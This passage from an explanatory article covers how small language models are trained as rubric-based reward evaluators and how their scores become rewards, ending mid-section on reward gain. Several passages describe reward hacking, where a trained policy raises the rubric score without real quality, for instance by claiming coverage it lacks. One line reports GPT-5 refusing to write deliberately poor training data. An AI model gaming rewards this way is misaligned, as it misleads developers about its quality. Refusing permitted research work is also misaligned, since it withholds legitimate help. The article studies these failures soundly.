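# Small language models as rubric-based reward evaluators, and how rubric rewards fail

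## What is a rubric-based reward evaluator, and why use a small model for it?

A rubric-based reward evaluator is a language model that scores another language model's response against a written list of requirements, called a rubric. The scores are then used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers use these evaluators to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice, writing long research reports and drafting documents. The method spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, mostly with large models as evaluators. Researchers are still working out whether a much smaller model can do the job, and what goes wrong when a model trains against these scores for a long time.

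### Rewards with and without an answer key

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples a response, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The reward can be the only feedback, so the policy doesn't need to be shown a correct response. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm in rubric work, the policy generates several responses to one prompt and the algorithm compares their rewards.

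The source of the reward therefore matters a great deal. For a maths problem with a known solution, a program compares the policy's final answer with the key. For code, it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works well for tasks that a program can check. But many valuable open-ended tasks are harder to score. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties they share: no automatic check of overall quality exists, a response has to meet several requirements at once, and many different responses are valid. A parent's question about a feverish child has all three. Two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common, so a program that matched them against a reference answer could fail both.

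The older solution for such tasks is a single preference score. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to give any response one number for overall quality, and the policy trains on that number. A developer can also skip the comparisons and prompt a language model for a mark out of ten. A single score works for almost any task, but it comes without reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) argues that preference-based reward models overfit to response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need many comparisons.

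Gunjal and colleagues present the rubric as a middle ground between a preference score and a maths answer that can be checked. It covers as wide a range of tasks as a preference score, but is easier to check because it splits "is this good?" into narrower questions. The evaluator still has to judge whether a response explains a point or only mentions it.

### What a rubric contains

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured instrument that specifies criteria for assessing performance across several dimensions and quality levels. The reward, in their account, is a weighted sum of the scores on the separate criteria:

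$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K.$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria in the rubric, $s_1$ is the score the evaluator gives the response on the first criterion, $w_1$ is that criterion's weight, and so on.

The literature uses "dimension" and "criterion" loosely, but it helps to distinguish them. A dimension is a quality, such as accuracy or clarity, that the evaluator scores for every prompt, usually on a scale such as 1 to 5. A criterion is one checkable requirement, such as "Names trouble breathing as a reason to seek urgent care," that the evaluator marks as met or not met. Criteria are often specific to a single prompt.

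Suppose a parent writes: "My three-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since last night. What should I do?" A made-up rubric for this prompt, with marks for two imaginary responses, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing or a child who is hard to wake | +5 | met | met |
| Explains that the dose of a fever medicine depends on the child's weight or age | +3 | not met | met |
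| Advises offering fluids often | +2 | met | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | not met | met |

The last line is a negative criterion. It describes a mistake, since doctors warn against aspirin for feverish children, and a response that makes the mistake loses points. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives one way to turn such marks into a reward, which is to add up the weights of all the criteria the response meets, including negative weights, and divide by the total of the positive weights (10 here). Response A gets 0.7. Response B meets more of the positive criteria but recommends aspirin, so it gets 0.6. A response containing only the aspirin advice would get −0.4. If the rubric has a single positive criterion, "the final answer is correct", this rule gives the ordinary verifiable reward, so the maths rewards are a special case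 of rubric rewards.

The ranking in this example also depends on the weights. If the rubric had given the aspirin criterion a weight of −2 instead of −4, Response B would have earned 0.8 and beaten Response A. Training would then have pushed the policy towards thorough answers with a dangerous line in them, even if the evaluator made no errors.

In the table, the evaluator scores each response alone. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this pointwise judging. The evaluator receives the prompt, one response and one criterion, and predicts whether the response satisfies the criterion. In pairwise judging, it receives two responses and picks the better one. A pairwise verdict can separate two responses that meet the same criteria, which would tie if each criterion were only marked met or not met. But a verdict on overall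 quality doesn't show which requirement the losing response failed, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 120 for 16 responses to one prompt. Pointwise judging also gives a ranking, by comparing the responses' total scores.

Whichever way the evaluator works, its score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. The parent wants sound help, but the policy trains on four marks in a table. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality the developer wants stays the same or falls. A small instance would be the evaluator giving the five points to a response that announces "this answer covers all the warning signs" and then lists none. The grading instructions in *OPD Before RL* (2026) describe the behaviour as text written to get credit under the rubric without supplying the substance.

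A rising rubric score during training is therefore weak evidence of a better policy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that the score will rise whether the policy has improved or has only learned the rubric's quirks. Scores don't always keep rising, however. In a small run in *Autorubric* (2026), the mean training score climbed from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. But when a score does rise, learned quirks may still be the cause. As a sensible check, the expert-guided experiment had two judges from other model families re-score the policy's answers without seeing the rubric.

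### From written principles to rubric rewards

Researchers in this field were steering models with written text before they used the word "rubric". Shan and Shao trace the idea to Constitutional AI, which in 2022 pioneered the use of explicit plain-language principles to guide a model's feedback on responses. It applied the same principles to every prompt. In 2024, Rule Based Rewards showed that short natural-language rules, which developers could combine, could serve directly as rewards for safety and controllability. Around the same time, the Prometheus project was training evaluators on custom scoring rubrics. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues, among others, used rubrics for individual prompts as the reward. According to *EvoRS* (2026), the newest methods generate or revise the rubric during training, while the procedures that turn marks into a reward have mostly stayed the same.

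Shan and Shao describe this history in terms from probability theory. A principle is a single dimension along which someone can assess quality. A constitution is a prior distribution over evaluation criteria, fixed before anyone has seen a prompt. Conditioning that distribution on a particular prompt gives a rubric. They intend this as a way of organising the methods, and the systems themselves need not perform exact Bayesian updating. Their survey describes reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle estimate of what matters. For example, many rubrics could fit the fever question, but training typically uses one of them. The made-up rubric above gives no credit for asking whether the child has other illnesses, so training hard on it gives a policy no incentive to ask.

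Several model developers now report using rubric-based rewards. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a "self-critique rubric reward" in which K2 ranks its own responses in pairs against a mixture of rubrics, some of which are designed to prevent reward hacking. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach from chat to coding, search and producing documents and other artifacts, with several alternative rubrics so that the policy does not overfit to one. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent, a model that searches and cites sources, with weighted rubrics for each question. In *Thomson* (2026), language-model judges score qualities such as completeness and style, subject experts write rubrics, and programmatic checks are kept wherever the outcome allows them. KMed-31B, a medical model from 2026, starts from the open-weight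 model Gemma-4-31B-IT, which also serves as its judge. It keeps answer matching for exam questions and diagnoses, and uses rubrics only for open-ended consultations. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of notes on the DeepSeek-V4 report, describes an arrangement similar to K2's, in which the policy acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify.

Where its size is clear, the evaluator is about as large as the policy, at a trillion parameters for K2 and 31 billion for KMed-31B. Small evaluators are still mainly a proposal from research papers.

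### The case for a small evaluator

There is no official size limit for a "small" model. Xie and colleagues test models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They say existing work has relied mainly on commercial models accessed through an API or on large local judges, which usually have at least 7 billion parameters.

The first reason to use a small model is the number of judgements that rubric scoring can require. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses for each prompt and generated rubrics of 7 to 20 items, so an evaluator that checks every item separately makes between 112 and 320 judgements per prompt. A training step with a hundred prompts would need 11,200 to 32,000 judgements, and each one involves processing the prompt and the whole response. The next step repeats the process with new responses from the updated policy. If the evaluator instead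 scores a whole rubric in one reading, each step needs 1,600 readings. That is still a lot of computation for a large model, and in the simplest setup the policy can't be updated until it finishes.

In one controlled setup, Xie and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter evaluator that generated its verdicts as text needed 10.7 times as much judging time as a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a probe, a small classifier that takes the verdict from the model's internal activations. The comparison shows how much time can be saved, but not how much of the saving comes from model size, because the scoring method also changed.

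Whether the saving matters depends on the scale of training. The run in *Autorubric* used 402 prompts, a fifth of them held back for validation, with an average of 7.44 criteria each. Checking one response to every training prompt therefore takes only about 2,400 judgements, and a team working at that scale may have little reason to build its own evaluator. The case for building one is stronger when responses are long, rubrics are large and training runs for many thousands of steps.

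Reproducibility is a reason to use a small open model at any scale. Xie and colleagues point out that a commercial judge is available only as long as its provider keeps offering that version. Once the version is withdrawn, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Another laboratory can download a small open model and run it on modest hardware. However, an evaluator that never changes also gives the policy a fixed set of quirks to learn, which could encourage reward hacking. Kimi K2's developers instead kept updating the critic during training, using responses to prompts with checkable answers.

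The most obvious drawback of a small evaluator is that it may know too little. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may not know which medicines are unsafe for a child, for example. A good rubric makes up for part of this. Gunjal and colleagues recommend self-contained items, which a judge can assess without outside context or specialist knowledge. "Recommends aspirin" is such an item, because the evaluator has to recognise the recommendation but needn't know why it is a bad one. To assess "gives safe advice about medicines", the evaluator would need to know the pharmacology itself. They also found that judges of every size agreed more with human preferences when given the rubric, and that smaller judges improved the most.

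That remedy works less well for criteria that are hard to word precisely. Xie and colleagues trained their probes to reproduce labels from GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, then checked a sample of those labels by hand, covering 600 decisions on 100 responses. The human marks agreed with GPT-4o's on 90.9% of decisions, weighted by importance. Disagreements were more common on softer criteria, such as completeness, specificity and clarity, than on hard facts or explicit constraints. These softer qualities are a large part of why open-ended tasks need an evaluator. A small model that copied GPT-4o perfectly would also copy its mistakes on them, and a test of agreement with GPT-4o would score those mistakes as correct.

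## How is a small model trained to score several dimensions?

An evaluator learns from examples that each contain a prompt, a response, at least one rubric requirement, and the mark the response should get. Developers have to build these before training, and any gaps in the examples carry over into the evaluator regardless of the training method.

### Building the examples

The training responses need to vary in quality, because an evaluator trained only on good ones could get nearly every mark right by always answering "met". Xie and colleagues took 3,000 prompts from the public collection released with *OpenRubrics* (2025) and had GPT-4o rewrite each rubric as six criteria, two for hard constraints and four for softer qualities. They then generated four responses to each prompt: one meant to earn full marks, one meant to fail, one meant to meet part of the rubric, and one from a model that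 never saw the rubric. They kept the 1,042 prompts whose responses included a full score, a low score and one in between. GPT-5 often refused to write deliberately poor responses or missed the intended level, so the team used GPT-4o for those.

Deliberately failing responses may also be too easy to spot. They averaged 0.89 points out of 10, while responses written without the rubric averaged 8.47. Telling those apart is easier than ranking two decent answers, which the evaluator has to do once the policy is competent.

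The marks can come from people or from a larger model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from 40,821 samples in which people had commented on responses in prose. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, turned the comments into yes/no statements such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the supporting words from the comment for each one. The researchers kept a statement only if every other person who commented on the response had made a similar point, which cut about 1.2 million statements to around 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted statements, and their majority answer matched the model's 88.9% of the time.

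Marks from a larger model are much cheaper. It cost about $2.43 to get GPT-4o's 3,766 verdicts for the probe that Xie and colleagues later used as a reward.

Next, the developers divide the examples into a training set, a development set for choosing settings, and a held-out test set. All responses to a prompt have to go in the same set. If the training and test sets both contained answers to the fever question, the evaluator could do well on the test by memorizing what a good answer to that question contains. Xie and colleagues put 417 prompts in the training set, 104 in the development set and 521 in the test set, and kept all four responses to each prompt together.

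Testing the evaluator on responses from models that contributed nothing to its training data is also useful, because the policy's own writing will change during training. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two unfamiliar 7-billion-parameter models to a science test, their probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Other methods of getting verdicts from the same model also did worse, so the new responses were probably harder to judge as well as unfamiliar.

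### Writing feedback and then a score

One way to train an evaluator is to have it imitate written assessments that end in a score. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) did this in *PROMETHEUS* with Llama-2-Chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The evaluator receives the instruction, the response, a rubric for one dimension, and a reference answer that deserves full marks. The rubric describes each score from 1 to 5. For clarity, a 1 might be "a parent couldn't tell what to do first" and a 5 "every step is in order and in plain words". The evaluator then writes its feedback, followed by a fixed marker phrase and a whole-number score.

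Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 also wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for each score. This gave 100,000 responses with feedback, 20,000 at each score, so the evaluator couldn't gain by favouring a common score. They also tried to keep responses similar in length across scores, so that the evaluator couldn't infer the score from length.

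The training loss is the ordinary one for language models, called cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z_1, \dots, z_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the feedback and score, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the evaluator gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The loss falls as the evaluator gives more probability to the teacher's text. The score is one token among many, so the evaluator is trained mostly on the wording of the feedback. The loss also doesn't account for the order of the scores. If the right score is 5, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "4" or to "1".

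The feedback still seems to help. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus had a correlation of 0.847 with the intended scores on rubrics that were new to it. Without feedback in the training data, the correlation was 0.673, and without the reference answer it was 0.626. The reference answer makes scoring easier because the evaluator can compare two texts instead of working out the answer itself. But a reference shows only one of the many good answers to an open-ended prompt, and an evaluator that relies on it could undervalue the others.

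Prometheus did much worse on data unlike its training data. On Vicuna Bench, which has shorter prompts, its scores had a correlation of 0.457 with GPT-4's. The researchers suggest this is because their training instructions were unusually long and detailed. Prometheus 2 followed in 2024. *mR3* (2025) trains multilingual evaluators with the same loss on reasoning followed by a score.

### Copying verdicts from a larger model

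When a rubric consists of criteria, the evaluator can learn to write a verdict on each one instead of a single score. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to copy the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter one. Prometheus was also trained on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation, but Yu and colleagues filtered those outputs first. They had the 32B teacher judge 2,000 examples from OpenRubrics, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. The teacher judged both responses against every criterion, and the researchers trained the 8B model only on outputs whose verdicts agreed with the known preference.

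The trained model was 93.2% accurate on 1,500 held-out pairs of responses, compared with 86.3% for the original Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues call this "rubric-level" accuracy, but the labels in OpenRubrics are preferences between responses, so the figure is probably a better measure of how well the model ranks responses than of how often each verdict is right.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, used a stricter version of this method to train a 4-billion-parameter evaluator called ReVeR. Their teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each response without access to the competing response or the human preference. A teacher with access to the preference can write a justification to fit it, but the small model will have to judge without that information. Liu and Wang used the preferences only afterwards, to decide which examples to keep. They kept 73.2% of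 41,388 comparisons. In most of the rejected ones, the teacher had given the higher score to the response people liked less.

ReVeR can also run short Python programs for checks that language models do unreliably, such as whether an answer has fewer than 200 words. The teacher used a program in 58.9% of its assessments, and the small model learned to decide which criteria needed one.

### Adding a numerical output

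The evaluator doesn't have to write its marks as text. As it reads, a language model turns the input into long lists of numbers, its internal activations. A developer can attach a small extra layer, called a head, that converts these activations directly into one number per dimension. If people have rated a response on $K$ dimensions, the head can learn from the average squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2,$$

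where $s_k$ is the human rating on dimension $k$ and $\hat{s}_k$ is the head's prediction. This loss does respect the order of the scale. Predicting 4 when the right score is 5 costs 1, while predicting 1 costs 16. All the dimensions come from a single reading of the response. The drawback is that disagreement turns into a middling score. If half the raters say 2 and half say 4, the prediction with the lowest loss is 3, which nobody chose. The HelpSteer datasets, which give numerical ratings for separate aspects of each response, suit this kind of training. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, learned this way from the first HelpSteer and several similar datasets.

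For met or not-met marks, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. The probes in Xie and colleagues' study learn this way:

$$L = -\big[\,z \log p + (1 - z)\log(1 - p)\,\big], \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the last token of the input, after the model has processed the prompt, the response and the criterion. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$. The label $z$ is 1 if GPT-4o marked the criterion as met and 0 if it didn't. If $p$ is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when $z$ is 1 and 2.30 when $z$ is 0, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

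Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. The developer also has to choose which of the model's layers to read. Xie and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer and chose the one that did best on the development set. In one sweep of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B, layer 16 did best, though its neighbours did about as well. A probe has few parameters to train, so it needs few examples. Training on 100 labelled questions gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 1,000.

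A numerical head can also learn from comparisons. *LexReward* (2026), a system for legal text, uses rubric scores to pick the better of two responses on one dimension and then trains a reward model for that dimension with the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big).$$

$R$ is the model's score, $y^+$ is the better response to prompt $x$, and $y^-$ is the worse one. The loss falls as $y^+$ scores further above $y^-$. LexReward trains a separate model this way for each of three dimensions, then combines the weight changes they learned into one model that scores all three. But Wang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry score such as −14.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

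### Rewarding the evaluator for correct judgements

All of these methods need a score or a piece of text for the evaluator to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the evaluator's verdict, such as a record of which response people preferred. The evaluator writes its own reasoning and verdict, and gets a reward if the verdict is right.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter evaluators this way and added a second task. The evaluator receives a prompt, two responses and a rubric generated by another small model, and must classify the rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing a response.

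Low-quality rubrics made a Qwen3-8B evaluator less accurate than it was with no rubric. On 300 difficult comparisons, it was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a high-quality one and 49.3% with a low-quality one. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so some of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted them. Still, the bad rubrics led the evaluator to wrong answers it would otherwise have avoided.

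To teach the evaluator to notice this, the researchers needed rubrics with labels, and they got them without human help. They measured how strongly an untrained copy of the model favoured the correct response:

$$m = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log p(\text{wrong}).$$

Suppose the model gives the correct response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, so that $m$ is about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 raises $m$ to 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 makes $m$ negative and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it only to 0.55 is neither, because the model still picks the correct response. The researchers sampled 16 rubrics for each comparison and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. With Tulu3-8B-SFT, one of their two base models, they found both kinds for 4,903 of 5,000 comparisons, which means that at least one of 16 plausible rubrics nearly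 always led the model to the wrong response.

The evaluator then trains with GRPO on the reward

$$R = R_f + R_p + R_r.$$

Each term is +1 or −1 before weighting. $R_f$ is for following the output format, $R_p$ for choosing the preferred response and $R_r$ for labelling the rubric correctly. In simplified form, the loss is the cross-entropy from before with a multiplier:

$$L = -A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

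The evaluator now writes the text $z$ itself, and the advantage $A$ is positive if this attempt received a higher reward than the others in its group and negative if it received a lower one. Training therefore makes successful reasoning more likely and unsuccessful reasoning less likely. After training, if the evaluator labels a rubric misleading, the system ignores that verdict and asks again without the rubric.

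With Qwen3-8B, C2 chose the right response 78.5% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. An evaluator trained with GRPO but without rubrics scored 74.7%, and the same evaluator scored 78.4% when given rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model. With Tulu3-8B-SFT, C2 raised accuracy only from 55.0% to 58.3%, while rubrics from the larger model raised it to 70.4%. This gap suggests that a weaker model can learn to disregard bad rubrics without being able to write good ones.

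It isn't clear that reinforcement learning is generally the better choice. *mR3* found it less effective than imitation in its setting. Liu and Wang used it to train the model that writes ReVeR's rubrics, rewarding rubrics that led to the known preference. Preference accuracy rose, but the rubrics became less faithful to the ones experts had written. Rewarding the correct preference doesn't discourage rubrics that reach it for the wrong reasons.

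### Taking a score from the trained model

How a developer trains a model only partly determines how they can get a score from it, and the same model can be scored in several ways. The simplest is a generated verdict, where the model writes its answer and software searches the text for "Yes" or "No". This works with any model, including one behind a commercial API, but it fails when the software can't parse what the model wrote. It also doesn't show how close the decision was.

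The log-probability margin avoids both problems. The prompt ends just before the answer, and the software compares the probabilities of the two possible next tokens:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, then $\Delta$ is about 1.10. Applying $\sigma$ gives 0.75, which equals 0.6 divided by 0.8, the total probability of the two answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes/no verdict as a one-bit version of this number that produces many ties and loses most of the ranking information.

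For a 1-to-5 scale, the equivalent is the expected score. The software takes the probabilities of the five score tokens, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the average score they imply. Here are invented probabilities for the clarity of two answers:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.95 |
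| Answer B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.55 |

For Answer A the sum is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.20 = 3.95. An evaluator that reports only its most likely score gives both answers a 4, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason evaluators' scores are inconsistent with their direct comparisons.

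*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the expected score consistently beat the most likely one, but that the advantage shrinks if the model reasons first, because reasoning often concentrates the probability on one score. Evaluators that write feedback before a score, as Prometheus does, may therefore gain less from using the expected score. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines the outputs of language-model judges, using both expected and written scores gave a rank correlation of 0.367, compared with 0.310 for expected scores alone and 0.263 for written scores alone.

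A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so it works only with models the developer can run. Xie and colleagues compared three readouts on untrained Qwen3 models, and the probe was the most accurate at every model size.

### How many questions to ask at once

An evaluator can score the whole rubric in one call or one criterion at a time. *CARE* (2026) uses a single call. Its prompt gives the model every criterion and requires one structured list that repeats each criterion word for word with a score of 0 or 1. This takes less compute than separate calls because the model reads the response only once. But a small model that paraphrases a criterion breaks the format, and one malformed list can invalidate all the scores. The model also sees its earlier scores while giving later ones, which may make scores on different dimensions more similar than they should be.

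Scoring each criterion in its own call keeps the scores separate and suits a probe, which needs one question with one answer. This takes more compute than scoring all the criteria in one call, although software can save some of it by processing the prompt and response once and reusing the result for each criterion.

It seems sensible to train the evaluator in the format it will use. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models to write verdicts for a whole rubric, then tested them on one criterion at a time. On their general-purpose test, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902 but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.888 to 0.846. The change of format may have contributed to the drop.

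Marks can also be either binary or on a scale. Wang and colleagues argue for binary marks because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. People agree more easily on whether an answer is concise than on whether it is concise or very concise. The researchers threw out the 13.8% of statements that people had described as only partly true, since "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.

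Some qualities come in degrees, and binary marks produce more ties than graded scores do. ReVeR scores mandatory requirements 0 or 1 and qualities such as vivid language from 0 to 100. Using a binary evaluator's probability as the score also gives finer scores, but a probability isn't a degree of success. A 0.5 for "explains the dose" may mean that the response gives half the explanation, or that the evaluator can't tell whether it gives one.

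### Errors that come from the teacher

A small model trained on thousands of examples can average out some of its teacher's random mistakes, because some scores are too high and others too low. But it will learn the teacher's consistent mistakes. If the teacher always gives credit for mentioning a topic when the answer should have explained it, the small model will learn to do the same.

Filtering by known preferences catches only some of these errors. In the fever example, Response A scored 0.7 and Response B scored 0.6. Suppose the teacher wrongly marks A as having explained the dose. A's score rises to 1.0, A still wins, and the example passes the filter with the wrong verdict. The filter also removes comparisons on which the teacher and the human raters disagree. Some of those are clear errors, but others are likely to be the close calls that a small model most needs to train on.

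Remaining errors in the labels can matter less once the verdicts are added up into a score. When humans checked GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with its ranking on 48 of 50 pairs, a higher rate than for single verdicts. The researchers had picked pairs with different GPT-4o scores, so the check did not cover ties.

Another problem with Prometheus was that its labels were the scores GPT-4 had been asked to aim for when it wrote the responses. Nobody had confirmed that a response written to deserve a 3 did deserve one. When GPT-4 graded such responses afresh, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74, while Prometheus's correlated at 0.86. Prometheus was therefore better than GPT-4 at recognising the score a response was written to get, which isn't quite the same as judging its quality.

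### Comparing two responses instead

Several of these projects depend on data from OpenRubrics, whose evaluator doesn't score responses one at a time. Liu, Xu and colleagues built the collection by showing a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and asking which requirements explained the difference. One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." From this pair the model derives a hard rule that the answer must negate the sentence, and principles such as keeping the original meaning. They then had the same model judge the pair using the new rubric, and discarded the rubric if it led to the wrong choice.

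They trained two models on the results, both with cross-entropy loss. One writes a rubric for a new prompt. The other, Rubric-RM, takes the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and predicts which response is better. The 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% across their benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for a Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics without this training and 61.7% for the best 7-billion-parameter competitor.

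Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang, who both worked on OpenRubrics, later built ReVeR to avoid two weaknesses in this approach. First, a rubric drawn from the difference between two responses can leave out whatever they have in common. If neither answer about the feverish child mentions trouble breathing, the rubric may lack a criterion for it. ReVeR therefore writes its rubric from the prompt alone. Second, a pairwise evaluator doesn't score each response individually, which GRPO requires.

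When Xie and colleagues tried Rubric-RM on their own data, the 8-billion-parameter version gave a readable answer for only about 40% of the pairs. Its best accuracy on those pairs was 57.5%, against 88.8% or more for their probe. The test favoured the probe, which had been trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same kind of data, while Rubric-RM was given an unfamiliar format. Liu and Wang report a fairer comparison on public benchmarks, where the 4-billion-parameter ReVeR had higher average accuracy than 8-billion-parameter pairwise models. But ReVeR also has a different teacher, different rubrics and a Python interpreter, so the result doesn't show how much scoring each response alone improved its accuracy.

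## How do scores on several dimensions become a reward?

An evaluator may give a response several scores, but GRPO uses a single reward for each response. The rule that combines the scores is called aggregation, and it determines which response gets the higher reward when two responses are good at different things. Most projects use a weighted sum.

### The weighted sum and negative criteria

For criteria marked met or not met, Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the total weight:

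$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the evaluator marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if it doesn't. The division keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with seven.

There are two usual ways to score negative criteria. One is to subtract points for a mistake, as in the fever example, where a response lost four points for recommending aspirin and the total was divided by the sum of the positive weights. The other is to give points for avoiding the mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

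The two treatments look different but rank responses identically. Let $T$ be the weighted total with negative weights included, $P$ the sum of the positive weights, and $N$ the sum of the negative weights without their minus signs. Then

$$R_{\text{subtract}} = \frac{T}{P}, \qquad R_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{T + N}{P + N}.$$

In the fever example, $P$ is 10, $N$ is 4, and the two responses have totals $T$ of 7 and 6. Subtracting gives rewards of 0.70 and 0.60, while crediting avoidance gives 0.79 and 0.71. Both formulas multiply $T$ by a positive constant, and the second also adds a constant. GRPO cancels these constants when it compares responses within a group, so the policy receives the same training signal either way.

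This stops being true if the developer clips negative rewards to zero. Under subtraction, a response containing only the aspirin advice has a reward of −0.4. Clipping raises that to 0, the same reward as a response that meets no criteria, so training no longer favors saying nothing over recommending aspirin. Crediting avoidance needs no clipping, and it gives the aspirin response 0 and the other response 0.29.

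### From rewards to advantages

For a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, GRPO computes each response's advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose an evaluator scores four responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Reward | Advantage |
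|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.06 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | −1.64 |

The average reward is 3.925 and the standard deviation is about 0.259, so A's advantage is (4.2 − 3.925) / 0.259, or about 1.06. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which makes all four advantages about 13% smaller.

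Training then makes A much more likely, B and C slightly more likely, and D less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces A's gaps in coverage along with its accuracy. The policy learns which features raise the reward only over many groups. As *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out, the optimiser receives only the total, with no separate signal for each criterion.

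B and C tie, although B is complete and clear but only passably accurate, while C is solid on everything. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that whenever an algorithm adds up the rewards before normalising them, responses with equal totals get equal advantages, however their separate scores differ. The tie is correct if the weights express exactly what the developer wants. But weights are usually rough guesses, and C would win with a weight of 0.51 on accuracy and 0.29 on completeness.

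Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how far apart the rewards are. If the four rewards were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same. A criterion that all four responses meet adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. A later section covers this problem.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A criterion's influence also depends on how strongly the evaluator's scores respond to it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this with a quantity they call the reward gain:

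$$\Delta_k = m_k - u_k.$$

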